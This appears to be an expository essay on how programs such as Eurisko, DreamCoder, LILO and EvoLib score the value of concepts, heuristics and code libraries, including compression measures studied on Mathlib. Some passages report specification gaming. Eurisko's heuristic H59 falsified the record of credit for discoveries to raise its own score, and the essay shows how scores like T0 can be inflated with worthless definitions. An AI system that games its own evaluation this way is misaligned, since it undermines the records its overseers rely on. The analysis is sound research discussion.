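This was also a retreat from the original design. Greiner (1981) wrote in *Overview of EURISKO* that the program's main advance over AM was its openness, since nearly everything in it was explicit and users could edit its inner workings with the same functions they used for facts about electronics or mathematics. Lenat had also wanted Eurisko to rewrite the code that controlled its main loop, but every attempt had led to bugs.

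### Two other rules that went wrong

Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that Eurisko had created. Eurisko had created this one too, so the rule applied to itself, and by luck it was among the first deleted. Lenat tells the story as a joke, but neither the scoring system nor any safeguard had caught the error. If Eurisko had worked through the list in a different order, it could have lost every heuristic it had learned.

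Eurisko did catch a mistake in the case of H12. This heuristic had often done well, and another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a good record. Like other rules, H12 had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test of whether it was. Eurisko generalised H12 by changing AND to OR between the conditions of the quick test, so that meeting any one of them was enough.

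The new version passed the quick test much more often. But it passed the slower test no more often than before, and the quick test took about as long as it always had, so the change gained nothing. Eurisko detected this from its records and deleted the new version. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic
- never generalise the quick test of a heuristic
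- never change the main connective in a slot

Most of these were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only with some probability and tracked the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

The correction worked because the altered H12 did not affect the evidence against it. Eurisko accurately recorded how often each test succeeded and how long it took. But H59 changed the very record that Eurisko would have needed to detect the problem with it, so Lenat had to find the problem himself.

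### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came from exploiting the rules of the war game Traveller. Entrants in the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament each spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about fifty parameters, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best.

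Eurisko altered the designs, ran simulated battles between them and compared the winner with the loser. It used the differences to form several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then ran battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved at a lower Worth and tried a very different design.

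The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's twenty ships sank about fifteen of them in the first exchange and lost five. After four exchanges, the fleet had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fifth exchange ended the battle.

Some of the designs exploited oddities in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. If the battle went badly, the other ships could withdraw behind it, make repairs and start again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

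Eurisko won the tournament in July 1981. For 1982 the organisers banned repairs during battle and made other changes, and according to Johnson they announced the final rules only about a week beforehand. Eurisko had kept a general heuristic from the first year, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme. It used this to find a new fleet of fast ships with no armour, and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

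### When exploiting a rule is a discovery

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules, and that this was fine because the goal was to win the tournament. He did not claim that it had learned anything about naval design. H59 had also found a loophole, but Lenat treated that one as a fault.

One difference is that the extra crew members made Eurisko's ships harder to disable, while H59 changed only the record of who had found Eurisko's conjectures. The conjectures would have been exactly the same without H59, so it would not have been useful for any purpose Lenat might have had for the program.

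The fleets are harder to classify because their value depends on what people want from them. Entrants wanted to win under the published rules, so for them a winning design was a good design. A navy would gain nothing from the 101st crew member. The organisers presumably wanted a contest that somewhat resembled fighting with ships, and they responded by changing the rules, as people usually do when they find a flaw in their scoring.

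Eurisko's work on its own programming language had mixed results. Lisp has two tests of equality, EQ and EQUAL. EQ is faster, but it can return false for two separate lists with the same contents. Eurisko adopted a rule of using EQ wherever possible to save time. The substitutions did save time, and some improved the program, but most introduced bugs. Eurisko later defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat considered a useful concept for programmers.

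A program that explores mathematics is in a position more like the organisers' than the entrant's, because nobody wants a high interestingness score for its own sake. If HR rates a concept highly because few of its stored examples satisfy it, the low count is a fact about the concept, just as it was a fact that the crew of 101 survived the first hit. But the concept's worth depends on something outside the score, and there is no tournament to settle it.

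### How far to trust the account

Most of this relies on Lenat's own account. He reported that about every twelve hours of machine time he went through Eurisko's output, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament and Eurisko 40%. Lenat's taste therefore regularly influenced the Worths that guided the program, and nobody can say how well Eurisko's scoring would have worked without it. According to the Greiner overview, from about three months before the first tournament, users were still making almost all of the significant changes to the system.

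H59 is less well documented than its fame suggests. Lenat's paper devotes one paragraph to it and does not print its code. Johnson is not an independent source. Still, Lenat had little reason to invent a fault in his own program, and the log shows that a rule like H59 was possible.

For decades, nobody could check Eurisko's results. Haase wrote a first version of the Cyrano program almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, which suggests that the descriptions were good enough to build from. But Haase then replaced its representation of concepts, so the later Cyrano did not test Eurisko's results.

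Lenat's files in Stanford's archive became public only after his death in 2023. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how a search for file names printed in the AM thesis led to the source code for both programs. White_Flame also complains that the published papers carefully avoided implementation details. Another programmer got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and anyone can now run Lenat's code in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system he used. The first release did not include the Traveller material, according to *eurisko lives*, a post on a forum for Traveller players.

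The recovered code confirms that Eurisko was a working program that applied heuristics to heuristics, but it may never confirm the story of H59. Eurisko made many of its changes at random and Lenat intervened every day, so a new run would probably produce different heuristics even if his description is fully accurate.

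## Compression as a measure of a good definition

H59 raised its Worth by editing a record of who had discovered what. Length is harder to falsify because anyone can count it again, which makes compression an attractive way to measure a definition. The method is to write out a body of mathematics in full, write it out again using the new definition, and count the symbols saved. Most of HR's measures, such as the size of a concept's table of examples, describe the concept itself, while compression measures how much shorter the concept makes the rest of the mathematics.

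A group, for example, is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules. The integers under addition and the rotations of a cube are both groups. The LessWrong post *the slogan strikes again* points out that without this concept, mathematicians would need a separate technical language for each subject, as the founders of number theory did. With it, they can prove a fact about all groups once, then apply it to anything they have checked is a group.

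### Reward for learning to compress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, used compression to explain curiosity, including that of pure mathematicians. On this account, data are beautiful to an observer who can encode them in few bits, but they are interesting only while the observer is still learning to encode them in fewer. Interestingness is therefore the rate at which beauty increases:

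I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

B(D, t) is the beauty of the data D to a particular observer at time t. For a program that learns in steps, Schmidhuber replaces the derivative with a difference:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode everything the program has observed so far. Both compressors must encode the same history, because otherwise the program could earn a reward just by moving somewhere with simpler data.

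Suppose the history is a list of the first 1,000 square numbers. Stored digit by digit, it takes about 18,000 bits. If the program finds the pattern and replaces the list with a 200-bit rule, it gets a reward equal to the bits saved, about 17,800. The next day the list is just as compressible, but the program gets no further reward for the same rule.

A program rewarded for improving its compression of data earns nothing in a dark room, where it can already compress the data almost perfectly, or from white noise, which it will never compress. Schmidhuber's first curious programs, from 1990, earned rewards for prediction errors, which noise produces endlessly. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement.

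Compression progress is useful for choosing what a program should explore next, but it is a poor guide to which definitions to keep. Most mathematicians last made compression progress on the definition of a prime number at school, and they still need that definition. A library should judge a definition by its lasting saving, which Schmidhuber calls beauty.

### A small library that proves a lot

Schmidhuber's programs compress their own observations. It is less obvious what a program doing pure mathematics should compress. In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) propose the set of all provable statements. The essay's preprint, listed under Bengio and Whitammer, describes a good library of theorems as a short one from which many provable statements can be derived in a few steps.

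They put this in words, but it is easy to turn into a formula. Let T be the library, L(T) its length in bits, and N(T) the number of provable statements that one can derive from it in at most k steps. The value of adding a theorem t then depends on two quantities:

gain in reach = N(T with t) − N(T)

cost = L(T with t) − L(T)

A good theorem adds a lot of reach for its length. The essay doesn't specify k or how to weigh reach against length, but the criterion still rules out some tricks. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" saves nothing, because the combined theorem is about as long as the hundred separate ones. An ugly variant of a known theorem adds length without reach if it is no shorter and no more helpful in proofs.

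Bengio and Malkin also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. If a program gives a conjecture a probability p of being true, the expected surprise of settling it is the entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A conjecture with a 50% probability of being true has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 99% probability has only 0.08 bits, so the program learns more by resolving the first. But entropy can't fully measure how interesting a conjecture is, because whether the 10³⁰th digit of π is odd also has an entropy of about 1 bit, and hardly anyone cares about the answer.

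The essay reports no experiments and acknowledges that the main objective takes too much computing power to calculate. It suggests looking instead at how often a theorem is used.

Counting all provable statements is also a problem, because the count hardly distinguishes deep theorems from dull ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give what they call the "silliest example" of how fast provable statements multiply, which is to join every pair of theorems with "and" and then keep doing the same to the results. Ignoring small factors, ten theorems become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. A dull theorem adds about as many of these statements as a deep one.

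The obvious remedy is to weight some statements more than others. Bengio and Malkin do something like this in a related test of how well a program that has learned from one set of theorems can predict whether other statements are provable. They suggest using part of Mathlib for the test. But people chose what went into Mathlib, and Bengio and Malkin wanted an objective that did not need human labels of interestingness.

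### Definitions as macros

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) made the idea measurable in *Compression is all you need*. They treat a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols and a definition or theorem as a macro, a name for a longer string. The wrapped length of an item is its length with all the available names in use. Its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after replacing names with what they stand for until none remain.

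They then ask how much a limited set of macros can shorten strings in two simple models. In the commutative model, the order of the symbols does not matter. If a language has one symbol and macros for 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of it, a string of 9,999 copies takes 36 symbols, nine of each kind, and no shorter string takes more. Each further macro multiplies the range of lengths by ten and adds only nine symbols to the worst case. Decimal notation works the same way. With several kinds of symbol, one can sort a string by kind and use such macros for each.

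In the non-commutative model, order matters. Two symbols can form 1,048,576 different strings of length 20, but only 21 if order is ignored, one for each possible count of the first symbol. Aksenov and colleagues proved that if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially, they cannot shorten every long ordered string by more than a constant factor, because there are too few macros for so many strings. Doing better requires a dictionary that grows almost as fast as the number of strings.

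These results are about covering every string up to some length. Particular strings can still compress very well, even in the ordered model. A million copies of the same symbol is one example. The paper's thesis is that human mathematics is a compressible region of this kind within a much larger space of valid deductions, most of which compresses poorly. For instance, a long logical formula may be false for every setting of its variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, and complexity theorists believe that for typical formulas no proof of this is much shorter than checking them all.

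### What they measured in Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues used the version of Mathlib from 17 October 2025. After merging a few entries that referred to each other, they had 463,661, including definitions and entries that Lean generates itself. To find the unwrapped length of an entry, they added up the unwrapped lengths of everything it refers to, counting repeats. An entry that refers three times to an item of length 10 and once to an item of length 4 has an unwrapped length of 34. Wrapped length was the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the Lean source, and depth was the longest chain of references down to the primitives. They found that:

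- median wrapped length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at almost every depth
- each extra level of depth roughly doubled the median unwrapped length
- each extra token in the source multiplied the median unwrapped length by about 1.3
- the longest entry, from algebraic geometry, had an unwrapped length of about 10¹⁰⁴

This pattern fits the commutative model with few macros better than either of the two non-commutative versions they considered. In one, there are few macros and they rarely contain one another. In the other, macros do nest, but there are exponentially many of them, mostly chosen at random, and wrapped length grows with depth. People instead choose relatively few definitions and deliberately build them out of earlier ones. Macros chosen this way could produce the Mathlib pattern in the non-commutative model too.

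When Aksenov and colleagues counted only definition-like entries as macros, the macros provided little compression. They call finding the right set of macros "a central problem". The result complicates using compression to judge definitions in particular.

### Two ratios and a random walk

The paper also proposes scores for individual entries. Reductive compression measures how much the library's names shorten an entry:

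T₀ = (unwrapped statement + unwrapped proof) / (wrapped statement + wrapped proof)

Deductive compression is the ratio of proof length to statement length, with names in use:

I₀ = wrapped proof / wrapped statement

For a definition, the defining expression takes the place of the proof. Aksenov and colleagues chose the letters to suggest "taste" and "interest".

They themselves show how to game I₀, using an example from the logician Sam Buss. The example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Its statement is short even when k is 10¹⁰⁰, but Pavel Pudlák showed that in a sufficiently rich system any proof of it has a length at least on the order of √k, which here is 10⁵⁰. Larger values of k give as many such theorems as one likes, all with enormous scores, but few people would find any of them very interesting.

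They therefore suggest a third score, modelled on PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. They combine the two ratios, after scaling them to a similar range, into J₀ = βT₀ + (1 − β)I₀, where β is between 0 and 1. An imaginary walker then moves around the library. With probability α the walker follows a reference from the current entry to one it depends on, and otherwise jumps to a random entry, favouring those with a high J₀. The chance of moving from entry u to entry v is:

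P(u → v) = α × (references from u to v) / (all references from u) + (1 − α) × J₀(v) / (sum of all J₀)

The score of an entry, I₁, is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Suppose a library has one lemma and two theorems that refer only to that lemma. J₀ is 1 for the lemma and 2 for each theorem, α is 0.5, and the walker always jumps from the lemma because it refers to nothing. The lemma then scores 0.43 and each theorem scores 0.29. The lemma's share would be 0.2 by J₀ alone, so its use in both theorems more than doubles its score. Aksenov and colleagues propose this measure but do not report a ranking of Mathlib by it.

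### The same ratio from useless definitions

A high T₀ is easy to get. For example, if the first operation is "add 1" and each new definition applies the previous one twice, the wrapped length of each new definition is always 2, counting only the uses of the previous definition.

| Level | Wrapped length | Unwrapped length | Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | add 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | add 4 |
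| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | add 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 512 | add 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 524,288 | add 1,048,576 |

These definitions are useful because they are the place values of binary notation, which let one add any number up to about two million in at most 21 steps.

The same chain could start with an operation nobody has any use for, such as "reverse the digits, then add 7". The first definition applies this twice, which turns 12 into 28 and then into 89. The twentieth applies it 1,048,576 times. If the starting operation again counts as one symbol, every length and ratio in the table stays the same. Each further definition doubles the ratio, so a program searching for a high T₀ could extend the chain forever.

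The random walk does not solve the problem. Every definition in the chain except the last has a later one that refers to it twice, and the walker often jumps to the top of the chain because the ratio there is so high. An entry's score rises when other entries use it, even if all of those entries are worthless.

In ordinary mathematics, too, a trivial statement can be very long when written out in full. Mathlib's entry "infinitesimal_zero" has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹. Aksenov and colleagues list it as a special case of a complex statement, and say that trivial special cases contribute little compression. For *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that generated and verified an equation involving the gamma function, the zeta function, the golden ratio and Euler's identity. Each part simplifies to 1 or 2, and the whole equation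 reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. Such an equation would have a high T₀ because the full definitions of those functions are long.

### Two claims about compression

The Mathlib data support the claim that human mathematics is compressible. Without nested definitions and lemmas, Mathlib's longest entry would need 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, so the library could not exist. But the evidence is weaker than the size of that number suggests. In the chain of digit-reversing functions, wrapped length also stays flat while unwrapped length doubles with each level, and any library whose entries each use a few earlier ones is likely to grow in a similar way. A better test would compare Mathlib with a library of equally nested but worthless theorems.

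Even if all good mathematics is compressible, a program that seeks compression may not produce good mathematics, because much of what is compressible may be no good. The digit-reversing functions are an example of compressible mathematics that is no good. Aksenov and colleagues say that T₀ could bias a program towards abstraction for its own sake, and that nobody has yet systematically compared their measures with human judgements of interest. Gangloff's study of Mathlib does compare other simple measures with mathematicians' choices.

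### Compressing a fixed body of results

Defenders of compression have a good reply to the digit-reversing functions, which is to fix in advance what the definitions have to compress. Barkeshli and colleagues, who share an author with the Mathlib study, give a formula for the utility of an abstraction A on a given body of material P:

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A)

Researchers who build libraries of program functions use the same objective. Suppose P contains 1,000 statements with the phrase "positive integer with exactly two factors", and cost is the number of words. Replacing the phrase with "prime" saves 5,000 words and the definition adds six, so U is 4,994. If only one statement mentions positive integers with exactly six factors, defining "hexal" saves five words and adds six, so U is −1. The digit-reversing functions appear nowhere in P, so U is negative for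 all of them, however large their ratios are.

This is a much better score, but it has two gaps. First, it measures only length, while each new name also slows a proof-search program by adding options to try. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate search time as bᴰ, where b is the number of options at each step and D is the number of steps. With 10 options and 12 steps, that is 10¹². New definitions that double the options reduce this to 64 million if they also halve the steps, but raise it to about 2 × 10¹⁴ if they save only one step.

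The formula also leaves out mathematics that nobody has written yet. The Legendre symbol would have scored reasonably well in Dirichlet's time, but a score calculated then could not have included the general theory that later justified it.

Then somebody has to choose P. It can't simply be whatever the program has proved so far, because a program could prove a thousand facts about digit-reversing functions and add them to P, and its definitions would then compress P very well. Mathlib is a more sensible choice, but its coverage is uneven and depends on what its contributors cared about and had time to formalise.

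Proof checking cannot make this choice either. Li and colleagues model a program that has a perfect proof checker and sees examples of valuable statements from the literature. If two theories of what is valuable agree about which statements are valid, the checker gives the same answers under both, so the program has to use the examples to choose between them.

Barkeshli and colleagues consider several ways to define the mathematics people care about. One is everything humans would discover if they carried on forever, and another is whatever people would accept if someone showed them each provable statement. No program today has access to either set. The researchers also expect interest to fade gradually rather than stop at a sharp boundary, which suggests weighting results instead of sorting them into two groups.

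They also suggest replacing the body of results with a class of problems. A program could receive random Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions, and earn rewards for solving them or proving they have no solutions. A definition would then be valuable if it helped the program do this, and nobody would need to list the important theorems in advance. But somebody would still have to decide that Diophantine equations matter more than reversing digits, and choose which equations the program should see most often.

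## Programs that build their own function libraries

Library-learning programs compress the solutions to a set of tasks. Researchers supply small problems, and the program writes code to solve as many as it can. It stores the functions that make its solutions shorter, and later solutions can call them. The tasks therefore determine what a function has to compress, and researchers can hold some tasks back to test whether the stored functions help with new ones.

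Much later work builds on DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a program that must write a function to fit a handful of examples in each task, such as [1, 2, 3] → [2, 4, 6]. On list problems, it started with general-purpose operations and 109 training tasks and added about 20 functions to its library. It first learned "filter", which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test. It used filter to find the largest element, used that function to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by collecting the nth largest element for each n. The sorting program makes five function calls but would need 32 if written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10⁷² years.

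### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve tasks from the training set. A neural network estimates which programs are likely to solve each task, and DreamCoder tries the most likely ones first. It keeps up to five solutions per task.

The abstraction phase looks for parts that the solutions share, which may not be visible in the code as first written. Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Both programs return an empty list if the input is empty, and otherwise change the first number and repeat the process on the rest. But the code for the change is in the middle, so the programs have no long stretch in common. DreamCoder rewrites them into equivalent forms, including one that takes the change as an argument. The rest of that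 form is the same in both programs. It is the function programmers call "map", which applies any operation to every element of a list.

This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder can search them because it stores them in a structure of about a million nodes, in which rewritings share their common pieces. It adds the function that most improves its score and repeats until no addition improves the score.

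In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the neural network that will guide the next search. Half the training examples are tasks it has already solved. For the other half, it assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, and searches for solutions to those tasks. The network learns to predict the solutions. The generated tasks help because DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a large network.

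New functions add options at each step of the search, but the network also makes up for this by ruling out most of them. When Ellis and colleagues removed either the abstraction phase or the dreaming phase, DreamCoder solved fewer held-out tasks. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The average search time fell from 235 to 40 seconds.

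### What a new function has to save

DreamCoder makes the same trade-off as the utility formula U(A), with its solved tasks as the material to compress. It chooses a whole library L to minimise a total length:

total = length(L) + sum over solved tasks of length(shortest rewritten solution using L)

Without the first term, the system could store every complete solution as a function and reduce each program to a single call. Removing the second term would make an empty library the best one.

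Suppose a pattern of 8 symbols occurs once in each of 6 programs. Defining it as a function takes 10 symbols, and each call takes 3 instead of 8. The net saving is 6 × (8 − 3) − 10 = 20 symbols. This saving depends heavily on the number of uses.

| Uses | Length without the function | Length with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 | −5 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| 6 | 48 | 28 | 20 |

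A longer pattern can save fewer symbols. A 20-symbol pattern that occurs in only 2 programs saves 2 × (20 − 3) − 22 = 12 symbols if each call to it takes 3 symbols and its definition takes 22.

DreamCoder measures a program's length in bits. A library assigns a probability to every program that can be written with it, and the program's length is −log₂ of that probability. If a library has 16 equally likely functions, choosing one takes 4 bits, and with 32 it takes 5. Adding a function therefore slightly increases the bits needed to choose any other, which partly accounts for the slower search.

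### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's method of rewriting programs takes a lot of time and memory. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a tool called Stitch that builds the function directly. In ordinary notation, their example has three programs containing these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in gradually. The partial pattern "3 + ?" matches four places, including the expression 3 + x in the second program. Refining it to "3 + a × b" leaves three matches, one in each program, and gives the best function for the example.

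Filling in a pattern can only reduce the number of places it matches, and a function can't save more than the full length of the code it replaces. Stitch uses these two facts to skip most of the search. For instance, if "2 + ?" matches only 2 + 4 and 2 + 1, which contain three symbols each, then no function made by filling in this pattern can save more than six symbols. Once Stitch has found a function that saves more than six, it can discard all of these candidates without checking them individually.

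Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and used about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed programs about as well or better. It processed collections of a few hundred programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these collections. However, Stitch compares programs as written, so it can miss a pattern that appears only after rewriting. Bowers and colleagues showed that the two methods can be combined.

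*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added language models to the cycle. A language model writes candidate programs, a conventional search looks for others, and Stitch compresses the results. A language model then gives each new function a name and a short description. In one run, Stitch extracted the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" and labelled it fn_42. The language model renamed it "vowel_regex", and LILO then defined consonants as everything else.

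Without conventional search, the language model solved 76.1% of string-editing tasks with no library, but only 53.2% with Stitch's unnamed functions. Adding names and descriptions raised this to 62.9%. An abstraction can therefore compress code very well and still hinder the system that uses it.

The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs. The version of DreamCoder compared here also reads task descriptions.

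| System | String editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with conventional search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO had the best average in every column. The fairest comparison is with the third row, which differs from LILO mainly in having no library. The library added less than one point in two of the three domains and 11 points in drawing, but LILO's drawing results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

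A second test gives better evidence that the libraries themselves help. Grand and colleagues froze each library and ran the same search with no language model. In string editing, the search solved 22.0% of tasks with the starting operations, 41.6% with DreamCoder's library and 64.3% with LILO's. LILO's language model was Codex, which is now very old, so the solve rates show little about current models, but the comparison between libraries is still informative because they shared the same search.

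### Do people choose abstractions for the past or the future?

All three systems evaluate a function using programs they have already written. In the worked example, storing a pattern that has been used once saves −5 symbols, so the program doesn't store it. But if there is a 30% chance of five more uses and a 70% chance of none, and each later use saves 5 symbols, the expected saving is −5 + 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 symbols, so the function is worth storing now.

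Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people make this kind of choice. They calculate the value of a set of functions H by multiplying each function's size by the number of programs that contain it, then adding the results without double counting. Retrospective compression chooses H to maximise this value over the programs seen so far, while prospective compression maximises its expected value over the whole sequence, including programs still to come. The researchers proved that even a very simple version of the retrospective problem, choosing one function for programs that are flat lists of symbols, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

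Participants reproduced patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They had six basic patterns, such as a line and a triangle, and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it as a single piece in later puzzles. The puzzles came in a fixed order, and the way they were related to each other differed between the two experiments.

In the first experiment, people could make each of the 14 targets by applying an operation to an earlier target and a basic pattern. Compressing past solutions works well here because finished targets reappear as parts of new ones.

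The second experiment had 16 targets in groups of four, each group built from a hidden pattern h. One target added a basic pattern to h, one subtracted a basic pattern from h, one took the overlap of the two, and one inverted h before adding a basic pattern. Hernandez Cano and colleagues chose the targets so that building one from another in the same group was never shorter than building it from h. A person who saved h on the first puzzle could use it on the next three, while the finished targets were much less useful for later puzzles.

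The main analysis reports 30 people in each experiment, although an appendix gives 26 and 25 after exclusions. People solved 92.4% of the puzzles in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. With helpers, they needed an average of 3.9 and 4.5 steps, compared with 8.6 and 9.6 operations without them. The targets became more complex as the experiments went on, but people took roughly the same number of steps.

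Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared libraries by how well each compressed the full sequence of targets, including those not yet seen when the library was made. In the first experiment, people and a retrospective program in the style of DreamCoder both came close to the best possible choice. In the second, people still came close, but the retrospective program did worse, as did GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting, whether or not it saw the earlier puzzles. The researchers conclude that people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect.

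The result is good evidence against purely retrospective compression, but the conclusion that people look ahead was reached only by ruling out alternatives. Nobody built a program that predicts the coming puzzles, so we don't know whether such a program would save the same helpers as people. People might also have saved h because it was a simple or symmetrical shape. GPT-5.2 was supposed to represent such preferences, but the shapes it favors may differ from the ones people find natural. Finally, the human library consisted of the helpers that participants saved most often. Pooling choices this way removes individual mistakes, so a typical participant may not have looked ahead as well as the group did.

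Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, describe what appears to be the first experiment in more detail. They recruited 34 people and excluded 4, which would explain the figure of 30. Participants saved many helpers early on and became more selective later. The share of steps that used a helper rose from 21% on the first puzzle to 87% on the last.

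Zhao and colleagues also found that the number of programs a library-learning model had to examine for each puzzle predicted people's solution times well, with a correlation of 0.82. The length of the solution in basic operations did not reliably predict them. If a library is meant to make problems easier to solve, it may be better to score it by how much search it saves than by how many symbols it saves.

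### Dependence on the tasks and the starting language

Much of a library learner's taste comes from the people who set it up. DreamCoder, for example, received numerical data for 60 laws and identities from physics exam revision sheets, and learned 93% of them by building functions for vector operations and inverse-square laws. These concepts are important in physics, but physicists had already chosen the laws that make them useful.

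The starting language also matters. For the physics tasks, DreamCoder began with arithmetic and functions such as map. When Ellis and colleagues gave it only a few basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, it rediscovered map and other standard functions, but this took about a year of processor time for 20 introductory programming tasks. They concluded that learning this much from so few operations was unlikely to be the best approach, and recommended starting with richer built-in knowledge.

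Language models reduce the human work these programs need, but don't eliminate it. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, which uses a language model to write planning concepts that people had to write by hand for an earlier version. It still needs a few example concepts as templates, because without these, language models tend to write concepts that are too specific or too broad. It also builds its library through a curriculum, an ordered series of environments.

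Another risk is fitting the supplied programs too closely. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies library learning to ordinary Python code. Its system, Librarian, uses a language model to generate several ways to rewrite a group of programs with shared functions. It rejects any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original, then picks the one with the shortest description. It measures description length by how predictable the code is to a second language model, rather than by the length of the code, because the shortest possible code is often unreadable.

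On sets of 30 competition programs, Librarian cut the description length by 47%, and the share of tests passed rose by 6 percentage points to about 91%. Its functions were used about five times each on average, but 38% were used only once. Librarian scores each complete rewrite as a whole, so a single-use function can be kept if the rest of the rewrite is good, even though the worked example suggests that such functions should be rejected.

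Kovačič and colleagues also tested the approach on held-out problems. Adding their selection step to ReGAL, an earlier library learner, raised its success rate from 49.3% to 69.9% on simple drawing tasks and from 90.2% to 94.7% on date-handling tasks. These gains show that compression can produce reusable functions, at least when new problems resemble the old ones. However, they caution that compression may not correlate with reuse, and say that measuring reuse across large code repositories is an open problem.

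None of these systems chooses its own problems as a mathematician does. In its dreaming phase, DreamCoder creates tasks by combining functions at random, but only to train its neural network. Ellis and colleagues write that "an important next step" is to build programs that choose problems out of curiosity or for aesthetic reasons.

### Scoring functions by later use

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to judge abstractions by more than their fit to past solutions. Many of them store "skills", pieces of code or written instructions that a language model can reuse. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) proposes replacing compression with a score called "representational empowerment", which favours libraries that equip a program to produce new things. In its example, a program that writes melodies merges separate functions for moving up and down in pitch into one that takes the direction as an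 argument.

EvoLib, which Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, waits for evidence. It samples several solutions to each problem, with different stored skills in the prompt, and estimates how good each solution is. It then gives each of the skills it used a score, called Future Information Gain:

Future IG = log(average score with the skill) − log(average score without it)

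If solutions score 0.6 on average with a skill and 0.4 without it, the skill gets a value of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. EvoLib averages these values over later problems and samples skills with high averages more often. A new skill has no record yet, so EvoLib also gives it credit if the solution it came from was better than the other attempts at the same problem.

With the same computing budget, EvoLib raised o4-mini's accuracy on problems from a high-school mathematics tournament from 57.0% to 77.4%. Most of this gain did not require a library, since generating many independent solutions and picking the best gave 74.2%. On a set of hard coding problems, EvoLib tied with a method that refines solutions to each problem separately. But performance fell substantially when Xu and colleagues removed Future IG, which suggests that later usefulness is a good guide to which skills to keep.

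Future IG records what happened after EvoLib stored a skill, so EvoLib can use it to correct a bad choice but not to identify a good one in advance. It also relies on the model's own estimates of its solutions, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.67 on one coding benchmark. Averaging over many problems reduces random errors in these estimates, but it would not remove a consistent bias toward a certain kind of wrong answer.

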